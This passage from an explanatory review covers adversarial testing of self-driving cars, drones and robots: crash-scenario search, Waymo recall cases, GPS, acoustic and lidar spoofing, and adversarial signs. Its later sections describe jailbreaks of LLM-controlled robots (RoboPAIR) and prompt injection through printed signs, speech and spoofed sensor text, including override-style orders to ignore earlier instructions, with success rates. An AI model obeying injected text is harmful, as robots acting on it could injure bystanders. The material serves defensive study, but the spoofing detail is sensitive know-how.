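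*D4+* (2025) searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car crash. A simulated attacker chooses how to accelerate and brake over time, using the results of earlier attempts to pick the next one. The paper warns that if one aggressive driver discovers such a manoeuvre, malicious drivers around the world could copy it. A fleet running the same software may react to it much more uniformly than human drivers would.

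If a search rewards every crash equally, the simulated attacker may learn to ram the self-driving car. An early solution, in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), was to reward the attacker only when the self-driving car was at fault and to penalise the attacker when it was at fault itself.

A stricter approach is to check whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the "careful and competent" driver described in UN Regulation 157 as their standard. They replay each crash with a mathematical model of that driver in place of the self-driving software. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the crash to the software.

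The answer depends on how quickly the model driver reacts and how hard it brakes. For a stationary obstacle, the basic calculation is:

stopping distance = v × r + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, r the reaction time and b the braking rate. At 15 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 11.25 + 18.75 = 30 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 28 metres ahead, this driver hits it, so the crash counts as unavoidable. A driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds needs only 26.25 metres, so the same crash would count as a failure of the software.

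Xiao and colleagues therefore checked their results with three driver models. Their main model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that their search generated, about twice the share for the best rival method. The other two would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and only 2.2% could not have been avoided by any of them. On roundabouts, the main model would have avoided 57.5%, partly because it responds by braking and many roundabout conflicts come from the side. The software under test was a research planner, so these percentages don't describe any commercial car.

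Testers can also build only scenes that a car could get through safely. CCTest uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation that is still manageable, then checks whether the software handles it. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 testing methods to 21 practitioners at a carmaker, who considered CCTest highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the limit. The practitioners were more sceptical of searches that simply maximise rule violations, because the resulting scenes could be unrealistic.

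DoppelTest, an older tool, puts several cars on the same road, each driven by a copy of the same driving system. If two of them collide, the tester can't blame an outside driver, because the software under test was driving both.

None of these methods determines legal liability. A driver who deliberately provokes a crash may be liable for it even if a careful driver in the other car would have avoided it. For security testing, whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash matters more than who is liable, because a crash that such a driver would have avoided shows that the maker has something to fix.

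### When the simulator is at fault

One of the CARLA bugs made an Autoware car crash into a building. Autoware kept steering further left to follow its path, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly. In another case, a CARLA map marked a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane. Kim, Liu and colleagues found these faults only by checking what each part of the system had done before the failure. An automatic count would have included both as faults in the driving software.

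Image quality is a bigger concern for end-to-end models because they drive from camera images. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. On a standard 0 to 1 measure of object detection, the end-to-end model UniAD scored 0.380 on the real images but 0.265 on the rebuilt ones, even from the original camera positions. Three metres to the side, it scored 0.242. AETHER did better than the other simulators in this comparison, but a model may still miss a pedestrian in the simulation that it would have detected on the road. The software therefore marks each moment as trusted or untrusted, depending on how far the car has strayed from the recorded route.

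Another problem with recorded traffic is that vehicles replayed exactly as they originally moved can't brake when the test car does something new, and may drive into it. Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflates the overall collision rate but undercounts collisions that the test car causes. They hold the test car responsible unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind, so a car that braked hard for no reason and was hit from behind would not be considered at fault.

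### The robotaxis that passed school buses

Failures on public roads help check these findings, because no simulator caused them. The robotaxi company Waymo issued several recalls in 2025 and 2026 and explained some of the causes in its filings.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out.

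Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the total was 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software with school buses in Austin in December. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual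 Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

The original DriveFuzz would probably have missed this failure. It has no rule about school buses and gives a good driving score to a car that passes one smoothly, so the search would move on to other scenes. It might even penalise the correct behaviour, since it counts a car that waits more than 60 seconds for a bus as stuck unless the tester has listed that stop as legitimate.

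A search with a realistic school bus and the right rule would have had a much better chance of finding the failure, especially if it compared software versions. CoCoMagic, another method in the review by Song and colleagues, runs two versions through the same scenes and looks for differences in the rules they break. It is meant to check changes like the August release. However, Waymo's fix passed the company's validation before deployment, and violations still followed. The public records don't establish whether the later violations had the same cause as the earlier ones, but they suggest that knowing which behaviour to test for was not enough.

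### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

Another recall concerned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the cars had either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

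Waymo updated its 3,871 freeway-capable cars in June, but California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November because of construction-zone incidents. The company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and announced another recall for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 recalled vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

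Scenario search is well suited to finding failures with the first cause. A tester could place cones on one side of a car and a hazard on the other, then vary their positions until the car drove into the closed lane. The second cause depends on how cones and signs look to the car's sensors, so a search with poor simulated images could easily miss it or report false failures.

Another recall shows that a simulator can seem to cover a danger it leaves out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. DriveFuzz adds puddles as invisible patches of low friction, which test whether the car can keep its grip, not whether it recognises water too deep to cross.

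The most promising case for scenario search may be the other recall Waymo announced in November. Claims Journal reports that a car was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A search could vary when and for how long the officer is hidden, much as the drone tests varied when a pilot took over.

Outside researchers can't run these searches on Waymo's software, which is one reason they keep testing Apollo and Autoware. Carmakers have access to their own systems but face other obstacles. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that AutoFuzz was promising, but many of their test scenes were recordings they couldn't freely change.

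The recalls are also a biased sample, because they include only failures that got past Waymo's testing. Any that the company caught before release remain private. The recalls can therefore show which scenes and rules Waymo didn't test, or didn't test well enough, but not what share of dangerous failures its tests caught. Crash totals from a search can't provide that share either, because a tool designed to find crashes doesn't measure how often they would happen in normal driving.

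## Feeding false signals to sensors

In the traffic searches, the cars' sensors worked normally, and the failures came from the driving software or the simulator. An attacker can also make the sensors give false readings. Even software with no bugs can then drive the machine into a wall, so a code review can easily miss this weakness.

Before a false reading can affect how a machine moves, the software usually combines it with readings from other sensors, smooths the result over time and plans a movement. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, traces errors through these stages. An error is more likely to reach the motors if it is large, precise and sustained. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that the survey lists, researchers had tested only four against software that combines several sensors. A high published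 success rate therefore often applies to one sensor or one AI model, and the whole vehicle may be much harder to fool.

### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civilian signals carry no authentication, so a receiver may lock on to a stronger counterfeit. The position loop then uses the false position and steers the drone off target.

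A sudden 100-metre jump in GPS position is easy to reject because it contradicts the motion sensors. A false position that starts close to the true one and drifts away slowly is harder to detect, but the attacker has to keep the signal convincing throughout. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that attackers can usually control the false position only to within metres. Self-driving cars also compare GPS with lidar and motion data, so an attacker may have to wait until the software relies mainly on GPS.

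Many drones use a plausibility limit, which rejects readings that differ too much from what the software expects. The limit can't be very tight, because genuine GPS readings are sometimes wrong by several metres. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports that most defences for single drones ignore errors below 10 metres. Ignoring these errors is often safe for a drone flying alone, but drones in a swarm also steer by one another's positions, so an error in one drone's position can affect how the others move.

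### How one false position makes other drones collide

In the swarms that Yao and colleagues studied, every drone broadcasts its position, and each one calculates its own velocity from three parts:

velocity = pull towards the destination + push away from obstacles and neighbours + pull towards the formation

Suppose drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on its right. An attacker spoofs drone 4, which moves away from drone 5 to correct its supposed position. The formation pull on drone 5 grows until it exceeds the push away from the obstacle, and drone 5 hits the obstacle. Drone 4 does not crash, so an investigator who examines only the crashed drone may find no sign of an attack.

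If the false signal is too short, drone 5 still passes on the right, and if it is too long, drone 5 swings all the way round and passes on the left. The researchers' search tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, records the closest distance as positive on one side and negative on the other. If the distance is +3 metres without an attack and −2 metres under the longest attack, some duration in between should bring it to zero, which is a collision. The tool finds that duration by binary search, as RVFuzzer does for settings.

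They tested two published methods of controlling a swarm, with 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size and false offset. The table shows the share of missions in which the tool found an attack that caused a collision or left a drone stuck:

| Control method | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
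| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms are more vulnerable because they are denser. The table doesn't show which control method is safer, because the Vicsek swarms flew past one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber swarms explored an area with 14. The percentages come from a search that could retry each mission many times, whereas a real attacker might get one attempt.

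An earlier version of the tool chose the wrong pairs of drones to test, so it found no attacks on the Olfati-Saber method. A team that had stopped there might have wrongly declared the method safe.

The evidence comes entirely from simulation. The researchers had no GPS transmitter, and broadcasting a fake signal outdoors would usually be illegal, so they changed the position readings in software. They left out wind and assumed that the attacker knows the route, the obstacle's location and the control method. Both methods also rely on GPS positions alone to avoid collisions. A drone with a working camera or lidar might detect the obstacle and stop, so the rates for such drones could be much lower.

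Encryption and consensus checks, two common defences, would not help. Encryption protects the swarm's messages from tampering, but drone 4 sends its false position in a genuine message. Consensus checks look for a drone that sends conflicting positions to its neighbours, and drone 4 sends the same one to all of them. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing GPS with other sensors on each drone and tuning the control method to tolerate position errors.

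### Shaking a motion sensor with sound

A drone's motion sensor contains a tiny mass suspended between electrical plates. When the drone turns or accelerates, the mass shifts, and the chip converts the shift into a reading. Sound can also move the mass, especially at its resonant frequency, just as small pushes at the right moments build up the motion of a swing. Mohan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IMUFUZZER*, describe the result as a wave added to the true reading:

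reported value = true value + A × sin(2πFt + φ)

A is the strength of the disturbance, F its frequency, t the time and φ its starting point in the cycle. The autopilot's filters remove some but not always all of the wave. A false accelerometer reading corrupts the drone's estimate of its speed, so the drone may overshoot a turn. A false gyroscope reading corrupts the estimate of its tilt, so the motors may roll it too far or in the wrong direction.

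Son and colleagues first proposed using this effect against drones in 2015 and tested it only on hovering ones. Other groups later extended it to accelerometers and learned to control the false readings more precisely. These attacks had inconsistent results on whole drones because the effect depends heavily on what the drone is doing.

IMUFuzzer therefore searches for a flight path and a sound together. It runs ArduPilot in software-in-the-loop simulation, first varying the distances between waypoints and then the angles of turns and climbs. It keeps the path on which the sound disturbs the drone most, then varies the sound's frequency and strength within limits measured on real sensors. To compare tests, it calculates the control error over a short window:

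error = ∫ [(|actual − target| + |mission − target|) / 2]² dt

The target is the intermediate value the autopilot is aiming for, and the mission value is where the drone should be. If a drone is 2 metres from its target and the target is 4 metres from the mission path, the average is 3 metres, and the error over one second is 9. The "resilience score" is 1 divided by the average error, here about 0.11, and a lower score means a more disturbed flight.

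Guided by this score, IMUFuzzer found an average of 113 mission failures in 24 hours, compared with 35 when it chose inputs at random. The researchers grouped similar cases into 23 distinct attacks, of which 19 ended in a crash and four in a serious departure from the route.

### Why the same sound crashes one flight and not another

A hovering drone can often tolerate a false reading because it needs little tilt and has thrust to spare, but a drone that is turning and descending has less margin for error. In one simulated flight, sound aimed at the gyroscope caused a roll error of up to about 20 degrees, and the drone kept flying. At a waypoint that required a sharp change in altitude, the error grew to more than 50 degrees and the drone crashed.

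Two other simulated flights used the same sound on different routes. One drone crashed after about six seconds. The other overshot its turns for about two minutes before it crashed 752 metres from its intended landing point.

An attacker doesn't need the exact route that IMUFuzzer found. Six of the 23 attacks worked during any change in the drone's motion, and 14 needed a single condition, such as a turn of more than 20 degrees. Only three needed two conditions at once. Most delivery flights include turns and descents, so testing only hovering will miss many of these attacks.

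Mohan and colleagues then tried one of the attacks on a custom-built drone, playing the same sound at its gyroscope on three missions. The drone hovered and flew a straight line with only minor errors, but it crashed on a route with more varied manoeuvres. This result supports the main claim about flight paths, but it is much weaker evidence that the other 22 attacks would work or that an attacker could reach a passing drone. Finding the right frequency took an extensive search on the sensor itself. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that such attacks must be aimed carefully from close by and can fail because of background noise or how the sensor is mounted.

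The drone in the flight tests crashed even though it had a second sensor with a different resonant frequency, which should make the attack harder. When two sensors disagree, the software has to work out which one is wrong, a problem that also contributed to the Zurich delivery-drone crash. Cross-checking worked better for the drone's heading, which ArduPilot regularly corrected using GPS, so false heading readings were not a main cause of any of the 23 attacks.

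Another defence is a recovery controller, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the drone should respond to its motor commands. If the sensor readings differ from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the controller temporarily uses the prediction instead. Small errors can stay below the threshold and go undetected. The prediction also becomes less accurate with every gust that the model leaves out, so it can replace a sensor only briefly.

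ArduPilot's failsafe often prevented a crash. IMUFuzzer found more than 500 cases in which the failsafe ended the mission, and the researchers left these out of their count of 23. But a forced landing may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a delivery or steal the parcel, so a security test should count those cases separately.

### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections:

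distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A lidar pulse reflected from a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts an attacker's pulse because it arrives through the same channel as a real reflection. A false pulse arriving after 100 nanoseconds would make an object appear 15 metres away. Enough false points can create a ghost obstacle that makes a car brake, and stronger pulses can drown out the real reflections so that the car drives on towards a person.

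Until recently, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing attacks only at walking pace or on stationary sensors, from at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that tracks an approaching lidar from 110 metres. They tested it on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane.

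The table gives their results at 60 km/h for two lidars. The Hesai sensor has pulse fingerprinting, which checks the interval between paired pulses to recognise the lidar's own signal. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that hid the pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: detected without attack | Livox: attack success | Hesai: detected without attack | Hesai: attack success |
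|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

The Livox results are strong evidence, because the detector found the pedestrian reliably at 10 to 40 metres until the attack began. The Hesai results are convincing only at longer range, because at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without any attack. A 50% attack success rate at that distance therefore shows no clear effect.

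Hiding the pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away is enough to be dangerous. The researchers put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 metres, excluding reaction time. If a car detects the pedestrian at that distance and takes half a second to start braking, it travels about 8 metres before it slows and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

But nobody has shown that result on a self-driving car at that speed. Sato and colleagues had a human drive the fast car on a closed private road while its lidar recorded data. Their self-driving vehicle, which ran Autoware with an older lidar, approached an inflatable car at 5 km/h. Without the attack, it stopped seven metres short, but with the attack it drove into the inflatable car. At 15 km/h, a ghost wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped.

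Both self-driving tests relied on lidar to detect obstacles. A commercial robotaxi also has cameras and usually radar, which may detect a pedestrian who has vanished from the lidar data. This is probably the most important difference between these experiments and an attack on a deployed car. But combining sensors doesn't guarantee safety. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that use one physical object to fool camera and lidar together, and others that make the false lidar data outweigh the camera data.

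The roadside device also had to keep a narrow beam on a small moving target. At 100 metres, a slight error in the optics or motor could move the beam by several metres. The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, so bends and bumps would make the attack harder.

Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that need to place false points precisely. Fingerprinting, which checks the interval between pulses, makes it harder to hide objects, but researchers got round it by sending so many pulses that some matched the expected interval by chance. Makers can't just add a longer code to each measurement, because the extra pulses could raise the laser power enough to harm people's eyes or could reduce the sensor's range.

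Some robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a stored map. False points can shift the match, so the robot steers using the wrong position, as it would with false GPS. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world demonstration of this on a robot travelling a long distance.

Vehicles could also compare what they detect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, proposed checking a car's lidar scan against those of its neighbours, assuming that an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time. Sharing helps because the other cars observe the same piece of road independently, whereas the other drones in the swarm attack had no independent measurement of drone 4's position and could only repeat its error. The lidar check fails if no other car is nearby or if an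 attacker can send false scans.

### Altered traffic signs on commercial cars

Most visual attacks fool the AI model that interprets the camera's images, while the camera itself still records light accurately. The false signal is a pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign, that makes the model miss the sign or report one that isn't there. If a self-driving car's model misses a stop sign, its output won't trigger the planner to brake for it. Unlike the printed text used for prompt injection, these patterns contain no instructions.

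Published attacks of this kind often had high success rates against research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of these attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They drove at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from about 50 metres away, on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun.

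The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack pattern, and succeeded in all three for the other two. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. In both successful cases, the same car failed to detect a stop sign, though it still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and they kept it in memory until they had driven past its location. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work every time the car could detect it. If it works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then:

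chance of hiding the sign throughout = pⁿ

chance of a fake sign being detected at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a camera looks for a sign at ten independent moments, a pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of hiding it at all ten. A fake sign that fools the camera 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being detected at least once. Real camera frames aren't independent because they resemble one another, but hiding a sign throughout is still harder than getting a fake one detected once. When the researchers took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the AI model.

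Memory can't fully explain the results on the real cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. A simpler and perhaps more important reason is that the researchers designed the patterns on publicly available AI models, and a pattern that fools one model often fails on another.

The tests measured whether a sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car braked. They still show that a tester should measure the whole system's response over a complete approach to the sign, because a success rate averaged over single images can be badly misleading.

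### Pulling a tracking drone closer

Some camera drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking model draws a box around the person, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If something makes the box shrink, the drone flies closer, as if the person had walked away:

new distance = old distance × (false box height / true box height)

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to shrink the box that a drone's tracking model puts around a person, which draws the drone closer. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the model puts the box around a small part of the pattern instead. If the box shrank to half its proper height, a drone following from 12 metres would move in to 6 metres.

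They flew three commercial drones ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 80% |

Xie and colleagues demonstrated on the Mini 4 Pro that a person can catch a drone with a net gun at nine metres. The two drones that crashed had much less distance to cover, so their higher crash rates don't prove that their tracking software is worse. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has checks that the smaller drones lack.

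In the laboratory, the best patterns designed with full knowledge of the tracking model brought the drone within half a metre in every trial. But for safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand, moving it forward until the box returned to its original size. The trials therefore did not account for the drone's momentum or any safeguards in the flight software. They also started from 6 to 12 metres away, so some began inside the nine-metre capture range.

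Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, which may be why it also transferred best between research models. More specialised patterns could keep shrinking the box as the drone approached, but on average they succeeded only 4% of the time against a model they were not designed for.

Consistency checks look for tracking boxes that move or change shape in ways a real person wouldn't. In tests on recorded video, a defence called PercepGuard detected 60.7% of the basic attacks but only 2.8% of those the researchers designed to evade it. A stricter defence, VOGUES, raised an alarm for 52.4% of the evasive attacks but also for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so a drone that used it would often stop following its owner in the rain.

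An independent distance measurement might work better. If a range sensor shows that the person is getting closer while the box indicates that they are moving away, the drone could stop and hover. Even without determining which reading is wrong, it could stay at least a fixed distance from the person.

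## Misleading the AI models that choose a robot's actions

The patterned umbrella worked because a tracking model misjudged a person's size, and ordinary flight software moved the drone based on that error. If a language model or a vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses the robot's actions, an attacker can try telling the robot directly what to do, either aloud or on a sign.

### Orders and observations in one input

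A hand-written controller receives commands on one input and camera images on another, so text in an image can't become a command. A model that reads both doesn't keep them apart so strictly. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, express this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

answer = L(V(image), T(instruction))

V turns the image into numbers, T turns the written instruction into numbers of the same kind, and L is the language model that produces an answer from both. Nothing guarantees that L will follow only the owner's instruction, so if the image contains a readable sentence, L may follow it as though the owner had written it.

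*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a simulated wheeled robot whose software reads the text on an object and passes it to a language model. The model replies with an action label, and fixed code converts the label into a wheel speed. The robot acts on a bad answer within seconds, whereas with a chatbot, a person would have to act on the answer first.

Three kinds of attack exploit this arrangement:

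| Attack | Who carries it out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The person giving the robot its orders | A conversation with the robot |
| Prompt injection | A bystander, or whoever left an object in view | To be seen or heard by the robot |
| Backdoor | Someone who supplies training data or tunes the model | Access to training, then a way to get a trigger word into the robot's input |

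Which defence works depends on the attack. Checking the speaker's identity may stop a bystander's prompt injection, but it can't stop a jailbreak by the robot's owner. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so a robot with one can pass every ordinary test.

### Jailbreaking the robots of 2024

The best-known early jailbreaks come from RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding them. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested it on three systems. The researchers had full access, including the weights, to NVIDIA's self-driving model Dolphins. They had partial knowledge of a Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with a GPT-4o planner. They could only talk to the Unitree Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5.

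The search uses several language models. One rewrites a request that the robot has refused, another scores how harmful the robot's new reply is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry out the reply. That check is the main addition to an older method for chatbots, which tended to produce either essays about harmful acts or code that called functions the robot didn't have. The search ran for at most ten rounds.

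The attack's success rate often reached 100% on requests that the robots refused when asked directly. It worked at all three levels of access, so keeping a model's details secret gave little protection. What counted as success varied. The Dolphins tests involved no moving car. They used seven short video clips, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote the dangerous driving plan it was asked for.

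Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these rates are weak evidence about today's robots. The models in Alt's 2026 tests differed widely, and simple reassurance or repetition worked on some of them without an elaborate search.

### Writing on signs

CHAI (Command Hijacking against embodied AI) tests prompt injection through printed text. The attacker can put a sign where the robot's camera will see it but can't touch the robot or its software. Burbano and colleagues tried this on four tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. A self-driving system called DriveLM had to decide whether to brake, turn or proceed. A tracking system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police force's car from the air. In the fourth task, another vehicle blocked a small robot car's way, so the right decision was to stop.

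A sign with an obvious order often fails. In one example, DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it went when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. They therefore automated the design. One language model suggests short phrases, and the software adds each phrase to a set of sample images and records how the target model responds. A second search then tries combinations of phrases and colours, and concentrates on those that work. The goal is to maximise a simple count:

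score = number of sample images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer

An attacker won't know exactly where the robot will be when it takes a picture, so it helps to design a misleading sign using many images. A landing sign designed for one image fooled GPT-4o in 84% of cases on that image, but in only 48% on new ones. Signs designed for many images fooled it in about 73% of cases on the original images and 71% on new ones.

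The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs, and the last two use printed signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
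| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The GPT-4o results are strong because the model almost never made these mistakes without a sign. InternVL2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights, made many of them even without one. In the driving task, it chose the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better.

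In the police-car result, the sign was lettering on a civilian car that matched the description CloudTrack was searching for, not an order. A human observer might also mistake a car marked with a police force's name for a police car, so this is closer to a disguise than to a hijacked command.

For the robot car, the researchers photographed the scene with the car's own camera in different light and from different positions, then scored the model's answer to each photograph. The rates therefore measure wrong decisions, not collisions. The best evidence that wrong answers lead to wrong movements comes from a drone simulator, where the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. Every run repeated the same approach to the same two roofs, so the result is evidence that the sign worked consistently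 in one place, but not that it would work over other cities.

A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 6% of cases when the researchers optimised only the colours, 26% when they optimised only the words and 73% when they optimised both. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so passers-by may not understand a sign that misleads the robot.

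GPT-4o's explanation for the robot car stated that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Alt similarly found that in most unsafe episodes, models flagged the hazard before acting. A tester who reads only the first half of such an explanation could conclude that the model had understood the situation and would stop.

The attacker in these tests had the advantage of being able to query the same model in advance and knowing the built-in instructions that the robot gives it. Both models are also old now. Newer ones still have trouble with misleading images, though not necessarily with text. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a November news report that lists Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 among its subjects, describes RoboSpoof, a test of visual tricks. Even the most cautious of the five systems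 was not fully protected against them.

Burbano and colleagues propose three defences but test none of them. Filters could look for text in the camera image or for evidence of an injected order in the model's answer. Further training could teach the model to ignore such text. Existing mathematical guarantees against adversarial patches might also extend to signs.

Simpler defences can also block legitimate instructions. A household robot could accept orders only from recognised users, but a self-driving car has to obey unfamiliar road workers. A model that couldn't read text would miss genuine closure signs, and Waymo's recalls show what can happen when a car drives past one. The researchers conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is much harder than detecting the instruction.

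### Text, sound and false surroundings

Dorzhiev tested three routes into a language model in June 2026, all in simulation. A TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, had orders to go to one zone, and the injected text tried to send it to another. The table shows the attack success rate over 100 runs for each combination of model and injection style:

| Model | Open order to ignore earlier instructions | Text posing as a system message | Text posing as the model's own formatting |
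|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Two models resisted every open order but none of the attacks in the other two styles. A tester who tried only open orders, the most familiar kind of injection, would have declared both models safe. The 61% for DeepSeek is probably an underestimate, because about 15 of the 100 runs timed out on a busy server and counted as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in about 72% of the runs that finished.

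The largest of the Llama models did worse than the smallest, so size alone doesn't protect a model. These results don't establish that small models are safer, because the tiny Gemma 3n failed every time and the models differ in maker and training as well as size.

To test attacks by sound, Dorzhiev ran computer-generated speech through a transcription program. DeepSeek followed the injected order in 97% to 100% of runs. In one case, the transcript had lost all the special formatting the attack was supposed to need, but the model still identified the intended command. The recordings went straight from file to program, so the test left out the room noise, distance and motor noise that a real attacker would have to overcome.

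The third route changes the robot's description of its surroundings. Software on the robot converts lidar readings into a short list of clear directions and adds it to the model's standing instructions. In all 90 runs, false readings made DeepSeek stop or turn away from an obstacle that wasn't there. Unlike the laser attacks on real lidars, this attack requires access to the robot's middleware. Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could send commands directly to the wheels.

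The attack is still worth studying because it is stealthy. A monitor that checks for strange motor commands would find none, and the robot would appear in the logs to be responding sensibly to obstacles. But that sensible response also makes the 100% figure weaker evidence against the language model, since a conventional planner with no other sensor would also turn away from an obstacle in its lidar data. Turning on authentication for ROS 2 messages blocks this route for anyone without valid credentials.

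### What a 10.2% bypass rate means

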